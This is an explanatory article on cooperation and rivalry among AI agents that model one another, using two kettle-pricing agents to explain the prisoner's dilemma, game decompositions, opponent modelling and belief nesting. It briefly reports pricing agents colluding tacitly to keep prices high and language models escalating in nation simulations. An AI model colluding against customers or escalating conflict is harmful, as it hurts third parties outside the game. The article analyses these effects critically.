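# Cooperation and rivalry among AI agents that model one another

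## Background: agents that share an environment and predict one another

Suppose two shops on the same street sell the same kettle, and each owner lets a software agent set the price. A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, in this case its shop's profit. Each agent tracks the other shop's price over time and can estimate what that shop will charge tomorrow. The agents may undercut each other until neither shop earns much, or they may both keep prices high without ever exchanging a message, so that customers pay more. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, describes the conditions that favour each outcome.

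Such encounters are becoming common. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expected them to spread because firms were already adopting agents in areas such as financial trading, and because an agent that adapts while it works has an advantage over a system that cannot adapt or must wait for a human. They also pointed out that software is cheap to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances. An agent will therefore often face a copy or near copy of itself.

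### A game with two prices

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's full rule for choosing actions; in a game played only once, it can be as simple as "price low". Suppose each pricing agent chooses between two prices and its payoff is its profit.

| | Agent B prices high (cooperates) | Agent B prices low (defects) |
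|---|---|---|
| Agent A prices high (cooperates) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent A prices low (defects) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B prices high, A earns 3 by pricing high and 5 by pricing low. If B prices low, A earns 0 by pricing high and 1 by pricing low. Pricing low is A's best response either way, and it is also B's because the game is symmetric.

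A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In symbols, $u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i'$, where $u_i$ is the player's payoff and $s_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's strategies. The only equilibrium here is for both agents to price low, since an agent that raised its price alone would drop from 1 to 0. Each agent ends up with 1, although each would get 3 if both priced high.

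This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. They seem to have seen it as a counterexample to the claim that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions. Albert Tucker later added the story, for an audience of psychologists, of two prisoners who are each better off confessing no matter what the other does. The order of the four payoffs defines the game: the temptation to defect alone (5) exceeds the reward for joint cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for joint defection (1), which exceeds the payoff for cooperating alone (0). Some authors also require the reward to be at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. Here the reward is 3 and the average is 2.5, so two agents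 that took turns undercutting each other would earn less than two that both kept their prices high.

"Cooperation" in this matrix means cooperation between two sellers. The buyers are not players, and their money appears only as somebody's profit.

A real shop can choose among many prices, and economists have two standard models of how such firms compete. In price competition, or Bertrand competition, each firm sets a price and buyers decide how much to buy and from whom. If two firms sell identical goods and have ample capacity and the same constant unit cost, each can profit by undercutting the other at any price above that cost, so in equilibrium both charge that cost. In quantity competition, or Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price adjusts until buyers purchase the total output. The equilibrium price is then above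 cost but below what a monopolist would charge, and it falls towards cost as the number of firms grows. In any market, the competitive price is the price at the Nash equilibrium of the pricing game played once, and any price above it is supracompetitive.

### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

The two shops' payoffs partly agree, but the degree of agreement differs in other games. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definitions and presents ten games for testing AI models that read images as well as text. In a common-interest game, every outcome gives all players the same payoff. One of the paper's examples is Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share a single score.

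In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play a simplified, zero-sum version of hide-and-seek in which each player picks one of two actions. If the picks match, the seeker gets +1 and the hider −1; if they differ, the payoffs are reversed.

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Both agents prefer earning 3 each by pricing high to earning 1 each by pricing low, but A's best outcome, earning 5 by undercutting B, is B's worst. Their joint payoff is 6 when both price high, 5 when one undercuts, and 2 when both price low, so they can gain or lose together as well as at each other's expense.

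Agents can have matching goals without having a common interest. Hammond and colleagues contrast two agents that want the same prize, when only one can have it, with two teammates who win or lose it together. The kettle agents have matching goals, since each maximises profit, but the profits belong to different shops.

Pure opposition is rare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of the simplest games, those with two players and two actions each. Classified only by how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure opposition is rarer still with three players, because two of them can usually gain by joining against the other. This can happen even when the three payoffs always sum to zero. Splitting a game's payoffs into a shared part and an opposed part gives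 a finer measure than the three labels.

### What it means to model another agent

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies, so each player acts as though it had predicted them correctly, as Dafoe and colleagues note. The concept doesn't specify how players arrive at these predictions. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the history of play and returns a prediction of some property of that agent. Much of the early work on such models concerned chess and similar contests, which is why researchers still say "opponent modelling" even when the other agent is a partner.

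The simplest property to predict is the next action. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as it has in the past. If agent B has priced high on seven days out of ten, A puts the chance of a high price tomorrow at 0.7. This forecast doesn't help A in the one-off prisoner's dilemma. If B prices high with probability $p$, A can expect to earn $5p + (1 - p) = 1 + 4p$ from a low price and $3p$ from a high price, which is less for every value of $p$. For the high price to be worth choosing, A would need to predict how B's price tomorrow depends on A's price today.

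An agent may also model another agent's goals. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers choosing between two problems to work on. One strictly prefers the first problem, and the other is happy with either as long as they work together. The flexible researcher needs to know the colleague's preference to be sure of choosing the same problem. Otherwise, the two may end up working on different problems, which is worse for both. Inferring goals is useful because a strategy is very hard to reconstruct from behaviour. A strategy covers far more situations than ever arise, and an agent with conflicting interests may have reason to disguise it.

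An agent may also model another's beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs. The order of theory of mind is the number of layers of "I think that you think" in that model. Xie and colleagues built computer opponents that reason in this way. The simplest only estimates how its opponent tends to act, while the higher-order ones model an opponent that is itself making such estimates.

Agents may also learn. Albrecht and Stone recount that early methods assumed the other agent's behaviour was fixed, so the modeller did not have to track changes in it. Suppose instead that B is a naive learner, one that adjusts its behaviour to its own rewards and ignores how others learn from it. A's prices today then also affect what B will do next month, and A can take this into account when setting prices if it models B's learning.

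Finally, one agent may be able to read the other's program, or may know that both run the same program, as when both shopkeepers bought their agent from the same vendor. Human players have never been able to model each other this way to the same degree. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same underlying model may reason about each other more easily.

How an agent acquires any of these models depends on how its developers built it. A reinforcement learner learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and it need not represent other agents at all. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary approach, in which each learner treats the others as part of the environment. Any predictions it makes about them are implicit in the habits that brought reward. The weakness of this approach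 is that the environment keeps changing, because the other agents are learning too. Some researchers therefore write the other agent's learning rule into the learner, so that it can calculate how its own actions will change the other's next update. This works only to the extent that the assumed rule matches the one the other agent uses. Other researchers let the learner plan over a period long enough to include many of the other agent's updates.

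Weis and colleagues trained sequence models, networks that predict the next item in a series, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Agents were given no label for the kind of partner they faced, so they had to infer it from the play. Agents trained against the fixed strategies learned to identify which one they faced and move to a best response within a single game, with no change to the network's weights.

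Language-model agents, which are large language models that repeatedly observe and act in an environment to reach a goal, can write down their models of other agents. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Anthropic's Claude play poker in sessions of 100 hands. The agents could keep notes in a file between hands in ten sessions, but not in ten others. The note-takers typically began with labels such as "aggressive player" in the first seven hands and moved on to conditional predictions by about the fifteenth. Many also wrote about how the others saw them. One wrote "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" (the turn is the fourth shared card) and then raised three times in a row with a weak hand until the opponent folded. The agents without a file produced no opponent models by the study's measure, but part of that gap comes from the design, since they were told not to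 write files and so had less chance to show a model. Of 56 labels in the notes, 55% pointed in the right direction, which is hard to distinguish from chance, although the more emphatic labels tended to describe players who stood out more.

An agent's good results are weak evidence that it models others accurately. When Xie and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the true beliefs of its hide-and-seek opponent, it chose a best response 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. In a separate test, where it had to infer those beliefs from past rounds, its reports of them were less accurate than a constant guess would have been. Jiang and Wang (2026) make the same point about negotiation in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, noting that an assistant can reach a good deal without predicting the other side. They audited 113 works on models that make such predictions and found only two whose main test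 compared a forecast with a real person's response to a move chosen by the system or the experimenter.

Records of past dealings cannot easily replace such a test. Jiang and Wang observe that negotiators often concede once they think a deal is near, so a model trained on such records may link concessions with deals without learning whether conceding would cause one. In their notation, the records show $P(Y \mid h, a)$, the probability of response $Y$ after history $h$ and an observed action $a$, but choosing an action requires $P(Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$, the probability of $Y$ if one sets the action oneself. The kettle agents could make the same mistake. If both shops raise prices every December, A may learn that its own increases come just before B's, and wrongly expect B to follow an increase in March.

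### Payoffs, conduct and outcomes

The word "conflict" can refer to a situation with opposed payoffs, hostile conduct by the agents, or an outcome that harms someone, possibly someone who is not a player. Any of these can occur without the others.

Agents with much in common can behave as enemies. Hammond and colleagues describe simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight nations. The models could choose peaceful actions, and some runs began from neutral conditions, but all five models tested (from 2024 or earlier) showed some form of escalation.

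Agents can also cause harm when their interests don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to follow American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle (move to the right) and another to follow Indian rules (move to the left). When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both drivers had the same goal, but each followed a convention that works well when all drivers follow it.

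Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one player better off and none worse off. This differs from everyday usage. In the pricing game, it is conflict when both agents price low and earn 1 each, because they could have earned 3 each, even though neither has done anything more aggressive than cut its price. It is not conflict when one agent earns 5 and the other 0, because the first would earn less in every other outcome. The definition also covers only the players, so a price war counts as a failure of cooperation between the sellers even though their customers benefit.

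Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" for the opposite case, in which rivals cooperate at the expense of a third party. The word usually implies secrecy, and often breaking a law or rule. They doubt that it carries over neatly to software, because it is hard to say that a simple trading algorithm intends to collude, and existing law may not cover what it does. In experiments with pricing agents, the most important form is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without making an agreement or exchanging messages.

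The payoffs alone do not show whether cooperation is desirable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, the payoffs are 4 for receiving without giving, 3 for a swap, 1 if both keep their caps and 0 for giving without receiving. This is a prisoner's dilemma with almost the same payoffs as the kettle shops'. But a swap between Bill and Rose harms nobody else, whereas cooperation between the two sellers makes their customers pay more.

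## How much of the payoffs is shared and how much is opposed

Any two-player game is the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. Let the matrix $A$ list agent A's payoffs and the matrix $B$ list agent B's. Then

$$(A, B) = \left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right).$$

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that every two-player game splits in exactly one way into a common part, which gives both players the same payoff, and a zero-sum part, in which their payoffs sum to zero. Adding the two players' payoffs cancels the zero-sum part, so the common part must give each player half the total. The zero-sum part is the remainder, half the difference between the two payoffs.

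For the two kettle shops, the split looks like this:

| Outcome | Payoffs (A, B) | Common part, to each | Zero-sum part (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both price high | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| A low, B high | 5, 0 | 2.5 | +2.5, −2.5 |
| A high, B low | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5, +2.5 |
| Both price low | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

If B prices high and A undercuts, A gains 2.5 in the zero-sum part and loses 0.5 in the common part, for a net gain of 2. If B prices low, A still gains 2.5 in the zero-sum part by switching to a low price but loses 1.5 in the common part, for a net gain of 1. The shops share an interest in high prices, but it is too small to outweigh what each can take from the other. If each shop earned 6 instead of 3 when both priced high, a shop that undercut a high price would lose 3.5 in the common part, and both pricing high would be an equilibrium. Both pricing low would also be an equilibrium,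 so the result would depend on what each shop expected the other to do.

Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two players should agree on if they can sign binding contracts and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they pick the same place. The beach is each vendor's best choice whatever the other does, so they both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, they would earn $680 together, but the second vendor's own profit would drop to $80. This outcome has the highest common part, $340 each. In the zero-sum part, the first vendor can secure $100 at the second's expense. Adding $100 to the first vendor's $340 and subtracting it from the second's gives $440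 and $240, which the vendors can reach if the first pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

The same calculation for the kettle shops gives 3 each, so the recommended contract is a price-fixing agreement. The formula has no term for customers, so it leaves out that the vendors' deal brings hot dogs to 80 more people and that the shops' deal makes kettles more expensive.

### Potential and harmonic games

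The split into shared and opposed parts mixes payoffs a player can influence with those that depend only on what others do. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) separates the two by dividing each game into nonstrategic, potential and harmonic components.

The nonstrategic component is the part of a player's payoff that its own action doesn't affect. Averaged over its own two prices, shop A earns 4 when B prices high and 0.5 when B prices low. This difference of 3.5 is more than A can ever gain by undercutting, but it doesn't affect A's best response because it depends only on B's price. Subtracting these averages for both shops leaves each with −1 when both price high and 0.5 when both price low. A low price still earns a shop 2 more than a high one if the other prices high, and 1 more if the other prices low. Both shops therefore still price low in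 equilibrium, but this now gives them their highest joint payoff, 1, compared with 0.5 when one undercuts the other and −2 when both price high. Candogan and colleagues show that changing the nonstrategic component alone can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes. The prisoner's dilemma therefore arises from the harm each shop does to the other, which neither has a reason to consider when setting its own price.

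In a potential game, a single function $\phi$ tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes its action from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the others keep theirs,

$$u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = \phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \phi(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The kettle game is a potential game. If $\phi$ is 0 when both shops price high, 2 when one undercuts and 3 when both price low, then each shop's gain from cutting its price equals the rise in $\phi$. In any finite potential game, players who make improvements one at a time must eventually stop, because each improvement raises $\phi$ and the number of outcomes is finite. They stop at a pure equilibrium, in which each player picks a definite action, rather than a mixed equilibrium, in which at least one player randomises.

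In a potential game, the players' incentives align with $\phi$, which need not measure anyone's welfare. In the kettle game, $\phi$ is highest where the sellers' joint profit is lowest. Researchers often describe potential games as games of aligned interests, which can therefore mislead.

In a harmonic game, the gains and losses from all possible switches by single players add up to zero at every outcome. The simplified hide-and-seek game from the previous section is an example. When the picks match, the hider would gain 2 by switching, and the seeker would lose 2 by doing so. After the hider switches, the seeker would gain 2 by switching, and so on without end. Harmonic games almost never have a pure equilibrium, but they always have a mixed one in which every player chooses among its actions with equal probability. When there are two players with the same number of actions, this is the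 only equilibrium.

### Whether learning settles or cycles

Learners also behave differently in potential and harmonic games. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, studied exponential weights, a standard learning rule that makes an action's probability grow exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far. Under this rule, the players' strategies settle in potential games, but in harmonic games, when the players adjust continuously, they return arbitrarily close to their starting strategies again and again.

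Whether play settles also depends on the learning rule. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, found that when players update in separate steps, the standard rules can trap them in an endless cycle of best responses. Adding a forward-looking step, in which each player extrapolates from recent payoffs, makes play converge to an equilibrium from any starting point. A cycle in the record of two trading agents is therefore evidence about their algorithms as well as their payoffs.

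Most games have both components. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, measure the balance with

$$P = \frac{\lVert \text{potential part} \rVert}{\lVert \text{potential part} \rVert + \lVert \text{harmonic part} \rVert},$$

where each part is the list of payoff changes it contributes to single-player switches, and the bars denote the length of that list as a vector. The prisoner's dilemma scores 1.00. Matching pennies, which has the same structure as hide-and-seek, scores 0.00. The battle of the sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places, scores 0.94.

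Bichler and colleagues then generated a million random games of each size and ran a standard learning algorithm on games from across the range. Play rarely settled in games scoring below 0.4 and mostly settled in games scoring above 0.6. The average score fell as they added players or actions, so by this measure large games are less likely to settle than small ones. Learning settled in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays either its own bid or the second-highest, but not in the all-pay auction, where every bidder pays and only one wins. The all-pay auction scored very low and has no pure equilibrium when bidders know one another's valuations.

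We can't always infer how learners behave in a game from how they behave in each of its components. Fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions, converges in two-player potential and harmonic games. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, note that it can fail on a combination of the two. They prove that it converges on every weighted mix of a game's potential and harmonic components if the original game has the same best responses as a zero-sum or common-interest game.

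The simpler split into common and zero-sum parts helps show whether small errors grow. In *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, Cheung and Tao (2020) studied chaos in the players' running payoff totals, meaning that tiny initial differences grow exponentially. Under multiplicative weights, the step-by-step form of exponential weights, the zero-sum part spreads nearby starting points apart and the common part pulls them together, so chaos follows when the zero-sum part is always the stronger. An "optimistic" version, which extrapolates from the last two payoffs, reverses these effects, so common interest produces chaos.

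### Four components of a shop's profit

Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, divide games more finely. Besides the nonstrategic component, they separate out the effect of a player's own action, and then split the remaining interaction into a common and a zero-sum part. For shop A, the result is:

| Outcome | Effect of B's price | Effect of A's own price | Common interaction | Zero-sum interaction | A's profit |
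|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 4 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| A low, B high | 4 | +0.75 | +0.25 | 0 | 5 |
| A high, B low | 0.5 | −0.75 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Both low | 0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Each component of the payoffs in a two-player game would, on its own, lead to different behaviour. If each player's payoff depended only on the other's action, every outcome would be an equilibrium. If it depended only on the player's own action, each player would normally have a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other does, and learners would settle on it. A common interaction can have several equilibria, typically including pure ones in which the players coordinate, and learners tend to settle on one of those. In a zero-sum interaction, players have reason to randomise, and learners following the standard learning rules cycle.

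Hwang and Rey-Bellet give the prisoner's dilemma as an example of the own-action component. The example fits exactly only if the temptation and the lone cooperator's payoff add up to the same total as the reward and the punishment. In the kettle game, 5 + 0 does not equal 3 + 1, so a small common interaction remains, and undercutting gains more against a high price than against a low one. Bill and Rose's cap exchange, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, fits exactly, so keeping one's own cap is always worth 1 more than giving it away.

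The cap exchange also shows that incentives reveal little about whether players' interests are shared. It can be compared with a zero-sum game in which each kept cap transfers 1 from the other player to its owner, and a common-interest game in which each kept cap pays 1 to both. A player gains exactly 1 by keeping the cap in all three games, so the best responses and the equilibrium are the same. But keeping a cap harms the other player in the zero-sum game and helps them in the common-interest game.

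Quantity competition is similar. In Hwang and Rey-Bellet's model, firm $i$ produces $s_i$ and earns $(\alpha - \beta \sum_j s_j)s_i - c_i(s_i)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe demand and $c_i$ is the firm's cost. Any two firms $i$ and $j$ each lose $\beta s_i s_j$ from selling into the same market, so this is a potential game. With three or more firms, it also has the incentives of a zero-sum game, because each pair's combined loss can be credited as a gain to a third firm. This doesn't change the third firm's incentives, since its output doesn't affect the size of that loss.

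### Correlation between realised payoffs

Each of these decompositions requires the full payoff table, which is seldom available for agents in a real market or a long game. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on the rewards agents earn in simulated play, called Shared Interests Correlation Analysis. The method simulates the game many times from a given position, with every agent following its usual policy. It records each agent's reward plus an estimate of its future rewards, then computes the correlation for every pair of agents, from −1 (one does well when the other does badly) to +1 (they do well together). The measure showed hostility between Austria and Italy in one position from Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances.

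The correlation depends on the agents' strategies as well as on the game, as the kettle shops show:

| How the shops choose their prices | Results that occur | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses its own coin | All four, equally often | −0.69 |
| Both follow the same coin | 3, 3 or 1, 1 | +1 |
| A coin decides which shop undercuts | 5, 0 or 0, 5 | −1 |
| Both always price low | 1, 1 | Undefined |

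The payoff table is the same in every row. A correlation of +1 means only that the shops' prices moved together, and the shops may still want to undercut each other. A cold month when everyone buys kettles could also raise the correlation without either shop having helped the other. Orner and colleagues therefore read the correlation as friendliness only where one agent's actions can affect the other's payoff.

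They also built a game in which three agents exchange private messages and then each declare the others guilty or innocent of a robbery. The agents ran on GPT-4, now an old model, and were told to play a con artist, a trusting and honest person, or a politician. The payoff rules stayed the same, but different mixes of personalities led to different patterns of cooperation. Cooperation can also depend on whether the agents will meet again.

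### Changing the units

One advantage of the correlation over the decompositions is that it doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Suppose B's developer records profit in a unit worth half as much, so that all of B's payoffs double. Chen and colleagues show that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number leaves every best response unchanged, but the doubling still changes the split. When A undercuts a high price, the common part now falls by 2 instead of 0.5. When B does so, the common part rises by 0.5, as if the undercutting benefited both shops. Bichler and colleagues' score for the game drops from 1 to about 0.91. Rescaling can even give a purely opposed game a common part. If the hider's payoffs triple, the average payoff in hide-and-seek is no longer zero, although the two players still want opposite things.

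Kalai and Kalai avoid this difficulty by assuming that payoffs are in money and that each player values every dollar equally. That is reasonable for two firms' profits. But when two agents' developers each chose their own reward scale, there is no natural exchange rate between the agents' rewards, so a statement such as "60% of their interests are shared" has no fixed meaning.

### Adding the buyers

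Even a correct measure of the sellers' common interest leaves out everyone else's payoffs. Suppose ten people each want one kettle and value it at \$50. A kettle costs each shop \$20, and each shop can charge a high price of \$40 or a low price of \$32. Buyers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the shops if the prices match. A buyer's payoff is the value of the kettle minus its price.

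| Prices | Shop A | Shop B | All buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | \$100 | \$100 | \$100 | \$300 |
| A low, B high | \$120 | \$0 | \$180 | \$300 |
| A high, B low | \$0 | \$120 | \$180 | \$300 |
| Both low | \$60 | \$60 | \$180 | \$300 |

For the shops this is still a prisoner's dilemma. The common part of their game is \$100 each when both price high and \$60 each otherwise, which always equals \$150 minus half the buyers' payoff. When the shops both switch from low to high prices, each gains \$40 and the buyers lose \$80. The game between the two shops is mixed-motive, but the total payoff is constant once the buyers are included.

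Which parties share an interest depends on the change being considered. If both shops are pricing high and A undercuts B, A gains \$20, the buyers gain \$80 and B loses \$100, so A and the buyers share an interest in the price cut.

The total stays at \$300 only because all ten people buy at either price. If two of them valued a kettle at \$36, they would buy at \$32 but not at \$40. Raising both shops' prices from \$32 to \$40 would then earn the shops \$40 more in total and cost the buyers \$72. The combined total would fall by \$32, which is what the shops and buyers would have gained from the two lost sales.

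Sellers can also have a common interest that buyers share. Chen and colleagues observe that sellers of the same goods compete for buyers but also work together to attract them to the market. If having both shops on one street attracted two more people who each valued a kettle at \$50, then at the low price each shop would earn \$12 more and the newcomers would gain \$36 between them. The sellers' common part can therefore rise whether buyers lose \$80 or gain \$36, and we can tell which happened only by looking at the buyers' own payoffs.

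## Predicting how a rival will respond

If the two kettle shops set tomorrow's prices at the same time, shop A only needs to predict B's price. If B sees A's price before choosing its own, A also needs to predict how B will respond, because a price rise that loses money if B keeps its price the same may make money if B raises its price too.

### Steps of reasoning

Level-k reasoning is a simple account of how players forecast each other, without assuming that their forecasts are correct. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about anyone else, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the usual example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so level 1 picks 33 and level 2 picks 22. Higher levels approach 0, which is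 the Nash equilibrium. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that the average in experiments is typically between 20 and 35, and that it moves close to 0 if the same group keeps playing.

Their cognitive-hierarchy model changes one assumption. A player who takes $k$ steps of thinking believes that the others are spread over all the lower steps, and gets the proportions among those steps right, but overlooks anyone who thinks as far ahead as they do. The share of players taking $k$ steps is

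$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Values of $\tau$ between 1 and 2 fit people's behaviour in nearly 100 games, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a default. At that value, 22% of players choose at random, 33% take one step, 25% take two and 13% take three. A two-step player in the number contest thinks 40% of the others are random and 60% take one step, so expects an average of 40 and picks 27. The model also accounts for games in which people come close to equilibrium at the first attempt, such as deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them.

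In the one-off kettle game, a low price is best whatever a shop expects its rival to do, so only the random players ever price high, however many steps of reasoning the others take. The random players do so half the time, so the model predicts that about 11% of shops will price high.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Level-k reasoning doesn't explain how an agent should revise its view of a rival during a long interaction. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. In the paper's example, one door hides a prize worth 10 and the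 other hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening for the tiger reduces the agent's reward by 1 and indicates the wrong door 15% of the time. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one.

Now suppose that a second agent is opening doors too. An ordinary POMDP has to treat this agent as noise with fixed probabilities, so it can't learn anything about it. An interactive POMDP puts a model of the other agent into the state:

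$$IS_i = S \times M_j,$$

where $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_j$ is the set of possible models of agent $j$. A model can be as crude as assuming that $j$ picks every action equally often. It can also credit $j$ with beliefs, preferences and rational choice, in which case $j$'s beliefs may include beliefs about agent $i$. To stop this nesting from going on forever, researchers number the levels. In the notation of *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs* (2020), an agent at level $l$ has the state space $S \times M_{j,l-1}$, so it models the other agent as reasoning one level down.

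For the kettle shops, the hidden state might be how many people want a kettle this month. A's state then includes both the demand and B's belief about it. If A cuts its price, B may take this as a sign that demand is weak and cut its own price too. A can allow for that before acting. The framework assumes that A can't directly rewrite B's model, so A can influence B's beliefs only through what B observes.

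Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi see two advantages in their approach over planning for a Nash equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria with no obvious way to choose between them, and an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do when the others aren't playing it. But with unlimited nesting, an agent can only approximate the optimal plan, not compute it exactly, so in practice the nesting has to be limited.

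### Where deeper modelling stops paying

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij tested how many layers of modelling an opponent are useful in four zero-sum games, including rock-paper-scissors. Their zero-order agent tracks how often its opponent plays each action and best-responds. Suppose A has mostly played scissors. A zero-order B expects scissors and plays rock. A first-order A puts itself in B's position, predicts rock and plays paper. A second-order B predicts paper and plays scissors. Each agent also tracks how well its predictions at each order have worked, and can switch to a lower order if that predicts its opponent better.

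The researchers matched each agent against an opponent one order below it in 500 runs of 20 games for each combination of learning speeds. First-order agents clearly beat zero-order ones, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order ones. Third-order agents had only a small edge over second-order ones. Fourth-order agents had essentially no edge over third-order ones, and whichever agent learned faster usually won.

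The gains also faded in a version of rock-paper-scissors with five actions, and in a bidding game that required planning over five rounds. The limit therefore does not seem to arise just because rock-paper-scissors has only three actions, so that predictions soon repeat. De Weerd and colleagues attribute it to the opponent's confusion. When a third-order agent begins to reason one layer beyond a second-order opponent, all the opponent's predictions fail. The opponent loses confidence in them and returns to simple play, then recovers when the third-order agent adapts to this. It therefore keeps changing strategy, which makes it hard to exploit. Modelling also helped less in a game where two actions were equally good replies, because the opponent's choice between them was harder to predict.

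The pattern was different in negotiation. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, used Colored Trails, a board game in which two players trade coloured chips to move towards private goals. A player earns 500 points for reaching the goal, 100 for each step towards it and 50 for each unused chip, so a trade can help both players even though each would like more chips. The players take turns making offers until they agree or one withdraws.

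| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Two zero-order agents | Can trade well, but each gains by adjusting less to the other; if neither adjusts, talks fail |
| First-order and zero-order | Talks succeed, but the zero-order agent can take the larger share |
| Second-order and zero-order | The same as with a first-order agent |
| Second-order and first-order | The second-order agent usually takes the larger share |
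| Two second-order agents | Roughly equal shares |

The first-order agent concedes because it understands that its partner may walk away, so a stubborn zero-order partner gets most of the benefit. A smarter agent can thus do worse than its simpler partner, though still better than if the talks had failed. Second-order agents signaled what they wanted by making some offers they expected the other side to reject. When two second-order agents negotiated, the learning speed that gave each its highest score also gave the pair its highest total. That total was still lower than the best that two zero-order agents achieved, partly because the second-order agents took longer to agree. Reasoning about the other side made cooperation more stable but did not make the best available deal larger.

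The researchers also had 27 students negotiate with the agents. The students' offers looked more like second-order reasoning when their partner was a second-order agent, although nobody had told them that their partners differed in this way.

An agent may be able to learn the same behaviour without representing beliefs. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, describe a model that was trained on records of people playing Colored Trails and did about as well as the agents with explicit theory of mind. They conclude only that enough experience of a familiar situation can replace such reasoning, not that the reasoning is useless.

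### Whether the rival follows or gives way

Correctly predicting a rival's reaction can make an agent gentler or more aggressive, depending on the direction of the reaction. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) introduced the standard terms. Two firms' actions are strategic complements if one firm doing more makes the other want to do more too, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. Prices are usually complements and quantities are usually substitutes, though unusual demand curves can reverse either.

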